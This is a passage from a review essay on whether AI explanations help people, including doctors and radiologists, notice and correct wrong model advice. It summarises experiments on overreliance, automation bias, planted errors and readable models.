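| | Attributions: alone | Attributions: with advice | Similar cases: alone | Similar cases: with advice |
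|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (130 decisions) | 95 | 114 | 88 | 114 |
| Advice wrong (78 decisions) | 31 | 16 | 38 | 34 |
| All (208 decisions) | 126 | 130 | 126 | 148 |

When the advice was right, people did equally well whether they saw attributions or similar cases. When it was wrong, attributions roughly halved the number of correct answers, while similar cases reduced it only slightly. People who saw similar cases were right 71% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the model alone.

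The similar cases showed participants how comparable cases had turned out and whether the model had been right about them, which attributions do not show. They did not verify the answer, since copying the true answer of the most similar case would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time. In 23 of the 78 decisions with wrong advice, the model had also been wrong on both similar cases, a warning sign that never appeared when the advice was right. Participants were right in 15 of these 23 decisions on their own and in 20 after seeing the advice.

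Similar cases could also falsely reassure participants. In 33 decisions, the model was right on both similar cases but wrong on the case being decided, and the number of correct answers fell from 13 to 9.

Participants' comments suggest why attributions did harm. One complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. Several gave up a correct answer because they felt unsure and could find nothing wrong with the explanation.

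Chen and colleagues treat their numerical results as exploratory because the sample was small. They also had no group that saw the model's answer without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether showing similar cases is better than giving no explanation. The results still suggest that Fok and Weld's rule is too narrow, because evidence that a model has failed on comparable cases can help a person reject its advice even if it does not establish the right answer.

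### Trust and agreement in judging car prices

Two experiments from 2026 examined why explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw a model's advice and could then change their answer. About half also saw SHAP values. The model was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time.

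On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. Afterwards, they rated how well they understood the model's reasoning, how competent they thought it was and how responsible they held it for the outcome. Among people who trusted the model equally and held it equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better made fewer harmful switches (an effect of −0.255). But people who felt they understood it better also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches (0.428 together). Overall, feeling that they understood the model was associated with more harmful switches (a net effect of 0.173).

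These opposing effects are plausible, but the experiment does not establish that they are causal. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanation. They measured trust and responsibility by questionnaire after the task, so people who had followed the model may have rated it as competent to justify their choice. The explanation itself correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), and chance could produce a correlation that size in a sample of 200.

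*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the November 2026 experiment in which advice was right on 75% of trials, also concerned used cars. Its 240 participants used photographs and technical specifications to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

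The results do not show that the explanations helped people only when the advice was right. Wrong advice made up a quarter of the trials, so a change in how people responded to it was harder to detect. A direct test also found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on the acceptance of right and wrong advice. The gain in accuracy depended on how often the model was right. Taken at face value, the changes in acceptance of right and wrong advice add about 3 points to overall accuracy when 75% of the advice is right. If only half of it were right, as can happen close to a decision boundary, they would add about 1 point.

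The same experiment tested the effect of showing participants separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate accuracy. Seeing the assessments agree still made participants more likely to follow the advice, raising acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cutting rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing them disagree made almost no difference. Participants seem to have taken the assessments for independent opinions, although both came from the same AI model and could easily share the same mistake.

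### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments provided 370 effect sizes, each for a separate comparison. They express each effect size as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

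People with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, but the experiments with and without explanations also differed in many other ways. Explanations could still affect individual decisions. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, gains on right advice and losses on wrong advice nearly cancelled out, so an analysis of overall accuracy would show no effect.

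Performance depended most on whether the person or the AI system was better alone. When the person was better, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, they did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks illustrates the difference.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
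| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This would fit the finding that highlights helped with easy biographies, although their meta-analysis compares whole tasks rather than easy and hard cases within a task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers experiments with generative AI and uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains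 over people working alone (p = 0.002).

That association is weaker evidence than it may seem that explanations help, because people may just have followed a better system more often. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the analysis exploratory, since experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways that improved results.

### Difficulty for the person and closeness to the boundary

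A case that is hard for a person may be far from the model's decision boundary, and a person may easily catch an error near it, such as the mistyped income that a payslip would expose. Results about difficult decisions therefore may not apply to borderline errors. Few of these experiments measured both how difficult a case was for participants and how close it was to the boundary.

| Experiment | Difficulty for the person | Closeness to the model's boundary |
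|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Share of unaided people who were right on each case | Model's confidence, above or below the median |
| Zhang and colleagues | Disagreement among unaided people | No measure |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Complexity of the maze | No measure; the AI was simulated |
| Chen and colleagues | Only whether each person's first answer was right | Rough sign from the balance of the attributions |
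| Matschak and colleagues | One rating of the whole task | No measure |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | No measure | No measure |

In each of the two review tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided the 50 reviews into halves at the model's median confidence, which was about 89%. Seven of the model's eight errors fell in the less confident half, so the error rate was 28% in that half and 4% in the other. The division is coarse, since a review with 85% confidence counts as uncertain even though it is some way from the decision boundary.

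One group saw highlights for both possible answers when the model was less confident, and only for the model's own answer otherwise. These participants agreed with the model less often on the uncertain reviews, as Bansal and colleagues had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The model was still right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so disagreeing with it more often did not help unless participants could tell which seven answers were wrong.

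The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people can recognise a borderline case from an explanation. If the attributions for and against an answer nearly cancel out, the case is probably close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues marked the explanations in which the two were most evenly balanced. The measure is rough because LIME only approximates the model, but it helped identify errors.

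| Attributions | Advice right | Advice wrong | Correct final answers when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly balanced | 23 | 41 | 9 of 41 |
| More one-sided | 107 | 37 | 7 of 37 |

The advice was wrong in 64% of the decisions with nearly balanced attributions and 26% of the others. Participants could have treated a near balance as a reason for doubt, but they corrected wrong advice about equally often in both types of decision (22% and 19%). Only a few remarked that the attributions pointed in both directions, and in one case a participant who noticed this went on to reject correct advice.

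## Experiments with doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors know things about their cases that most online participants do not. According to Chen and colleagues' theorem, people need such knowledge to use an explanation to spot a model's mistake, so explanations should protect doctors better than newcomers to the task. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians both right and wrong advice on cases with a known answer. Expertise helped in several of these experiments, but even very experienced doctors followed a good deal of wrong advice. Much of that advice was also wrong in ways that have little to do with a decision boundary.

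### Heat maps from biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest of these experiments in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. MDedge reports that accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

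On two vignettes without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Six more vignettes came with a model's predictions, and for three of these the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% (points) |
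|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, which rules out a full recovery but leaves open anything from slight harm to recovery of more than half the loss. The researchers would have needed roughly ten times as many clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.3 points.

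*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' own University of Michigan, describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. US regulators have asked developers to let clinicians review a model's reasoning, and this model's heat map showed clearly bad reasoning. It highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

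Clinicians still had to work out most of the error themselves. The heat map showed which parts of the image the model relied on, but not which property of the bones mattered, that this property was a proxy for age, or how much lower the prediction would have been for a younger patient. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, it was sound but very incomplete. A statement that the model raises the likelihood of pneumonia for anyone over 80 would have been easier to check. Jabbour later made the similar point that clinicians must first understand what an explanation is communicating.

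### Whether experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether long practice helps radiologists catch wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the next step in a patient's care. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

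| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. But the very experienced group still chose the wrong category more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion. These radiologists had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five of them, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Every radiologist in the experiment had access to a heat map in the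 interface, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

A more recent mammography study tracked radiologists' eyes and found a likely cause of some of these errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. In those cases they also looked at the image less closely, with fewer and shorter fixations. Skitka's students also neglected gauges that would have exposed the mistake. A heat map cannot easily prevent this error of omission, because the AI has no finding to highlight.

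*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), the most direct comparison of doctors with the public, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin diagnosis. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes the version published in August 2026, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which suggests that practice matters as well as medical knowledge.

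The physicians resisted the AI less when they saw its answer before forming their own. The difference in tasks may help explain why the radiologists did so much worse. Radiologists often disagree about the right BI-RADS category for a mammogram, so a suggestion that is one category off can look defensible. A wrong diagnosis of a skin disease may be easier to reject if the rash plainly looks like something else.

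Experience seems to matter less for how much doctors gain from explanations on average. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. Among the 61 dermatologists included in an analysis of experience, the gain had almost no correlation with experience (−0.08). Explanations don't always produce such a gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. These averages don't show whether the doctors caught more of the model's errors.

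### When the explanation and the advice disagree

An explanation can describe a patient accurately when the diagnosis is wrong, or inaccurately when the diagnosis is right. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated the accuracy of the explanation from that of the diagnosis in an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays. For each one, a model suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The suggestion came with no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heat map for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both a heat map and a written explanation for 20.

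Three expert radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct on a scale from 1 to 7. Correctness differs from faithfulness, since a heat map that accurately shows a model relying on the wrong part of the chest is faithful but deserves a low rating for correctness. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the middle of the ratings, which gave four types.

| | Higher-rated explanation | Lower-rated explanation |
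|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong advice | Misleading | Revealing |

The four formats led to about the same accuracy overall, but their effects differed widely depending on the quality of the explanation and whether the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong and the explanation was one of the better ones, written explanations made participants 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the model than no explanation did. Heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when their quality did not match the correctness of the advice, as in the confusing and misleading cases. When the two did match, heat maps and text together worked best, with accuracy 7.1 points above text alone and 4.5 points above heat maps alone.

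A bad explanation can be useful because it alerts readers to a model's error. In one example, the model wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanation helped participants see the mistake. Improving explanations is therefore risky, because a method that always gave plausible medical reasons would remove this warning without making the model more accurate. The written explanations were somewhat like this. The model wrote them after choosing a finding, in a style learned from radiologists' reports, and participants agreed with the model more often when they read them (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other formats). Participants also preferred the written explanations and estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate, although all four versions were equally accurate.

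In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same double effect with a language model's own mistakes. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 exam questions each, asking which of five drugs to prescribe. The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o (a 2024 model, since surpassed), and then revised their answers. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

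The recommendations were right 73% of the time, so the net gain was 3.3 points. If the explanations had the same effects on cases where the model was right only half the time, the gain would shrink to 0.7 points. If the model's accuracy were below about 44%, explanations would do more harm than good. Its accuracy on close calls could easily fall that low with five drugs to choose from, although with only two options that would be worse than chance.

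Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to the way a language model produces its reasons. The model writes them from the case and its own answer, without access to the truth, so a wrong answer comes with reasons as fluent as a right one. They write this assumption as

Pr(e | x, θ) = Pr(e | x)

where e is the explanation, x is the recommendation and θ is the correct treatment. Once someone knows the recommendation, the explanation contains no further evidence about the correct treatment. But the students treated it as evidence. They revised their beliefs as though explained recommendations were right 88% of the time when they were in fact right, and 79% of the time when they were wrong.

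The chest X-ray experiment shows where this assumption may be too strong. Radiologists in Kayser and colleagues' study rated explanations of wrong advice much lower than explanations of right advice, so the content of the explanations did contain evidence of whether the advice was right. Only a reader who could compare the explanation with the X-ray could have used that evidence. Fluency doesn't indicate whether advice is right, so a reader who judges by it will find wrong advice as persuasive as right advice.

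Skill did not fully protect Khanna and colleagues' students either. When the model was wrong, the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves did 12.4 points worse with explanations. Overconfident students with weaker knowledge gained the most overall (9.9 points). The competent students may have lost the most partly because they had more right answers for bad advice to spoil. A capable doctor with a borderline case resembles these students, often starting with the right answer but having good reason to doubt it.

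### Scrambled explanations for insulin doses

In the experiments above, the explanations came with the advice they were meant to support. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) instead attached nonsensical explanations to a working model's recommendations in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their system suggests insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the ten factors or combinations of factors that mattered most. In the main test, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units unaided, 1.01 units with the suggested dose and 0.89 units with the explanation as well. The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant.

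For another ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions without telling the clinicians, so that the explanations no longer made medical sense. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians. He and colleagues conclude that bad explanations can do harm even when they accompany a useful recommendation.

The result is hard to interpret because the benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence in it. A clinician would have scored lower either for sensibly losing confidence after noticing that the explanation made no sense or for mistakenly changing a good dose because of it. The test was also very small, with eight people and ten cases.

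### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors often find out later what happened to a patient, so they might discover a model's mistakes from experience even if they cannot spot them in a single case. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI system had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. Both groups actually responded identically to the drug, and the physicians saw no explanation for the labels.

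| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug does not work (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
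| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and afterwards believed that it worked better for those patients. An earlier experiment by the same researchers had found this pattern in the general public.

Following the labels also deprived the physicians of evidence they needed. In the first experiment, they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. They left about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and their average rating of the drug for that group was almost exactly right. But a lack of untreated patients cannot fully explain the physicians' misjudgments. In the second experiment, they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, saw them recover as often as the treated ones, and still rated a useless drug as moderately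 effective.

The only medical facts the physicians had were the label, the treatment and the outcome, so their training gave them little advantage. Vinas and colleagues also note that participants may have assumed that the AI system had already passed proper tests. The experiments therefore show that doctors can fail to learn from outcomes when they have no other information, but they do not show that doctors are unable to correct a model.

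### What the experimental designs do to the figures

Wrong advice is usually much more common in an experiment than in practice, because researchers need enough of it to study. In the main set of mammograms, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62% correct, worse than the 70% they would have achieved by copying every suggestion. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have averaged about 77%. The fall in accuracy on wrong advice is therefore more informative than the overall score, which depends on how many wrong suggestions the researchers chose to include.

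However, people may behave differently when errors are rarer. Kahn and colleagues noted that earlier research found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. A doctor who has seen a model succeed 200 times in a row may check the next case less carefully than a participant who has just noticed two of its mistakes. Experiments with high error rates could therefore overestimate the total harm while underestimating the risk from each wrong recommendation.

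Simulated advice is justified because planting errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, but measuring its effect also requires a suitable comparison. All 27 radiologists in the mammography experiment had the supposed AI's help, so there is no unaided score for the same images. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to categorise, that difficulty would explain some of the fall in accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, but they averaged over three diagnoses per patient. If a model's bias affected only one of the three, the average would understate the harm to that diagnosis.

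Vignettes also remove things that help doctors catch mistakes, such as the chance to examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. Doctors treating real patients also have stronger reasons to be careful. Many vignette studies leave out the interruptions and deadlines of a real clinic. Some of the participants were students, and Vinas and colleagues relied on people recruited online to say truthfully that they were doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats results from simulated reading experiments as suggesting hypotheses rather than demonstrating effects. The review also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even after training in AI literacy.

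### Small shifts near a threshold

Doctors can also be influenced by advice without accepting it outright. In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues' *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. Some of these reversals might have happened anyway, since experts do not always give the same estimate when they judge an image twice.

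The low rate conceals a more general pull towards the AI's figure. One common measure of this pull is the weight of advice,

(F − I) / (A − I)

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. The pull was stronger under time pressure. It was weaker among experts with more professional experience and among those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

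Suppose that a laboratory runs a genetic test only on samples with at least 20% tumour cells. An expert who correctly estimates 24%, sees an AI estimate of 14% and averages the two will answer 19%, and the patient will miss the test. If the expert's estimate is 60% and the AI's is 50%, averaging gives 55% and the test goes ahead. Averaging is often a reasonable way to use a second opinion, but in the first case it causes harm because it moves the answer below the threshold. Someone reviewing the expert's answers would find this harder to spot than blind acceptance of the AI's estimate.

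### Planted errors and borderline errors

These experiments differ greatly in how close their wrong advice came to being borderline.

| Experiment | Source of the fault | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Models trained to rely on irrelevant features | Gross, with high stated likelihoods |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong categories that the researchers chose | Planted, with no model score and so no margin |
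| Vinas and colleagues | Labels unrelated to patients' responses | Gross, affecting a whole group of patients |
| He and colleagues | Scrambled explanations of a model's doses | Gross, but in the explanation |
| Kayser and colleagues | A model's own mistakes, selected by the researchers | Probably both borderline and confident |
| Khanna and colleagues | GPT-4o's own mistakes | Probably both borderline and confident |
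| Rosbach and colleagues | Inaccurate estimates of a percentage | Varying in size, with no threshold |

If explanations do not help doctors notice gross errors, they plausibly will not help with borderline ones either, though this is not certain. Bone density is an absurd reason to diagnose pneumonia, and if a heat map that highlights it does not alert clinicians, one that highlights a slightly misjudged shadow on the lung is unlikely to do so. A borderline error may come entirely from good reasons given slightly wrong weights.

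Wrong advice could do less harm near the decision boundary if doctors working alone get fewer of those cases right. Doctors also have less reason to defer to a model that gives a probability of 0.52 than to one that gives 0.95. The 11.3-point drop in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment followed confident predictions, so it should not serve as an estimate of the effect of predictions shown with low confidence.

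Khanna and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence on whether showing a model's uncertainty protects people from its errors. Some students saw only the recommended drug, while others saw the model's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. When the model was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation and by 6.6 points for those who saw probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities left students uncertain and the explanation then swayed them towards the wrong drug. In their simulations, a system that explained only its most confident recommendations did better than one that always gave explanations.

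## Whether showing more of the reasoning helps

The loan officer missed the mistyped income because the screen did not show it, so an obvious remedy is to show more. A designer can lengthen the explanation, replace the model with one people can read in full, or have a language model write out its reasoning step by step. Each option lets people check more but also requires them to read more. The extra material helps only if it includes whatever determined the recommendation and the person notices that something is wrong with it.

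### Complete explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues found early evidence in favour of fuller explanations when they varied the soundness and completeness of a music recommender's explanations. They gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight recommended songs each, with explanations on paper, and asked after each song why the program had chosen it. They scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting wrong statements from right ones.

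In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people given explanations high in both soundness and completeness got three of the four highest scores, while most people given medium explanations scored near the bottom. Explanations that were sound but incomplete, like the loan officer's, also left people with some of the poorest understanding. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and medium detail to work best. People who saw the program's real decision rules voiced doubts or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others, and an overview of the whole process may have helped them make sense of the rules.

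This ranking is tentative because each group had only four or five people. The study also measured how well people understood the program and did not ask them to detect its mistakes.

Two findings by Kulesza and colleagues matter more for borderline cases than the ranking does. First, participants could not tell what kind of explanation they had. They rated separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People with incomplete explanations also answered much like people with unsound ones. Second, every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one of the sheets listed all its inputs. A loan officer could likewise wrongly assume that the model had taken account of an applicant's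 recent promotion.

For 13 of the participants, the sheets also gave the program's confidence in its prediction for each song. In the published examples, it was 93% confident about one song and 54% about another, so the second song was close to the boundary between "like" and "dislike". Only two people mentioned the confidence figures. A bad song does the listener little harm, so doctors might pay more attention, but the result shows that people can overlook a sign of a borderline case even when they are shown it.

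### Models that people can read in full

Rudin proposes using models simple enough to read in full, which removes the problem of faithfulness because the explanation is the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether reading such a model helps people correct its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

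Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. In most experiments, the model used either two or eight features. The researchers matched the two versions so that they gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, and showed every participant all eight facts about each one. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

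To test whether people would catch a large mistake, the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at $1.5 million, of which $700,000 came from the second and third bathrooms. The weights showed the cause of the error, yet people who could see them stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. With the readable two-feature model, the average estimate was $1.48 million.

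The same people were the best at predicting the model's output, so they had understood the model. Evidently, people who can predict a model's output do not always notice when it is wrong. The later experiments were designed to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
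| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear effect |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | Harmful |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out that the apartment was unusual | No clear effect |

One possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed more accurately, so when the model's price was too high, they had just guessed a higher number than the others. But the harm persisted in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights also distracted people from the apartment. They did not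 measure attention, so this is an inference, though the effect of the warning supports it.

The warning was that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that people should take this into account. It helped them correct the price whether or not they could see the model's weights. It gave them a reason to look harder at the case but no information about the model. Software can give such a warning when a combination of inputs is rare, but it would not flag a mistyped income that looked ordinary.

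Showing people more of the model also hurt their performance slightly on ordinary apartments. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, and they deviated most from its prices when following them would have helped. Their own estimates were less accurate by up to about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

These results weaken the case for readable models as a safeguard when a decision is being made, but they leave much of Rudin's argument intact. A developer or auditor with time to study the weights could check how the model prices a tiny apartment with three bathrooms, and correct it before anyone uses it. The experiments also tested a bad weight rather than a bad input, which can be easier to spot, since comparing an income with a payslip is easier than judging whether $350,000 is too much for a bathroom. And because a price estimate has no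 threshold, the experiments did not test borderline errors.

### Leaving the reader some of the work

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations, which deliberately leave something out, in a path-finding task with 264 people and a proofreading task with 210. Partial explanations resemble the cognitive forcing that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied in *To Trust or to Think*, because people who receive only part of a solution have to think about the rest.

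The partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, notes that they were less effective than showing the complete solution. The experiments are therefore evidence that showing part of a solution is better than showing none of it, but not that withholding the rest helps people.

They also do not show that the loan officer's explanation is harmless, because the officer cannot work out the mistyped income from the debts and late payments. In the route and proofreading tasks, the reader can do the work that the designer left out. Someone given half a route still has the whole map, so they can work out the other half and check whether it leads where the AI said. A proofreader still has the sentence.

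One way to tell whether an omission removes evidence is to ask whether a careful person with unlimited time could reconstruct the missing part from what they have. If they could, an ideal decision maker loses nothing, and a real one may benefit from having to think. A loan officer with the applicant's full file open is somewhere in between, because the payslip is there but nothing directs the officer to it. If checking each of the seven hidden factors takes two minutes, finding the error could take 14 minutes, compared with two if the screen had listed income. An officer with 40 files to get through will probably not check all seven.

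The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that how much of the reasoning an explanation shows matters less than how hard it is to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes the explanations they tested. Written turn-by-turn directions gave the whole route but did not reduce overreliance in mazes of any difficulty. Other explanations drew the route on the maze. In one, the line stopped where the route ran into a wall, which showed less of the route but made the mistake easy to see.

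A real system could seldom offer that last kind of help. The software could stop the line at the wall only because it had data showing that the route was blocked, and a real system with that data would not have recommended the exit. Designers can make evidence easier to check, but they usually can't mark the error for the user, because they would fix any error they knew about.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

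Language models can write much longer explanations than a list of weights, and can present them as arguments. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether the form of an explanation matters. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

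| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy over no advice (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed right diagnosis with right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right diagnosis with wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnosis with wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

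Only the step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain over no advice. Its gain was 7.2 points larger than that of the diagnosis alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

These radiologists also had better advice, which can explain part of the gain. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 diagnosed one more case in 20 correctly than it did in the diagnosis-only version. Since radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 91% of the time, one more correct diagnosis could raise their average accuracy by at most about 4.5 points. That could account for more than half of the 7.2-point gain, and the confidence interval is wide enough for chance to account for the rest.

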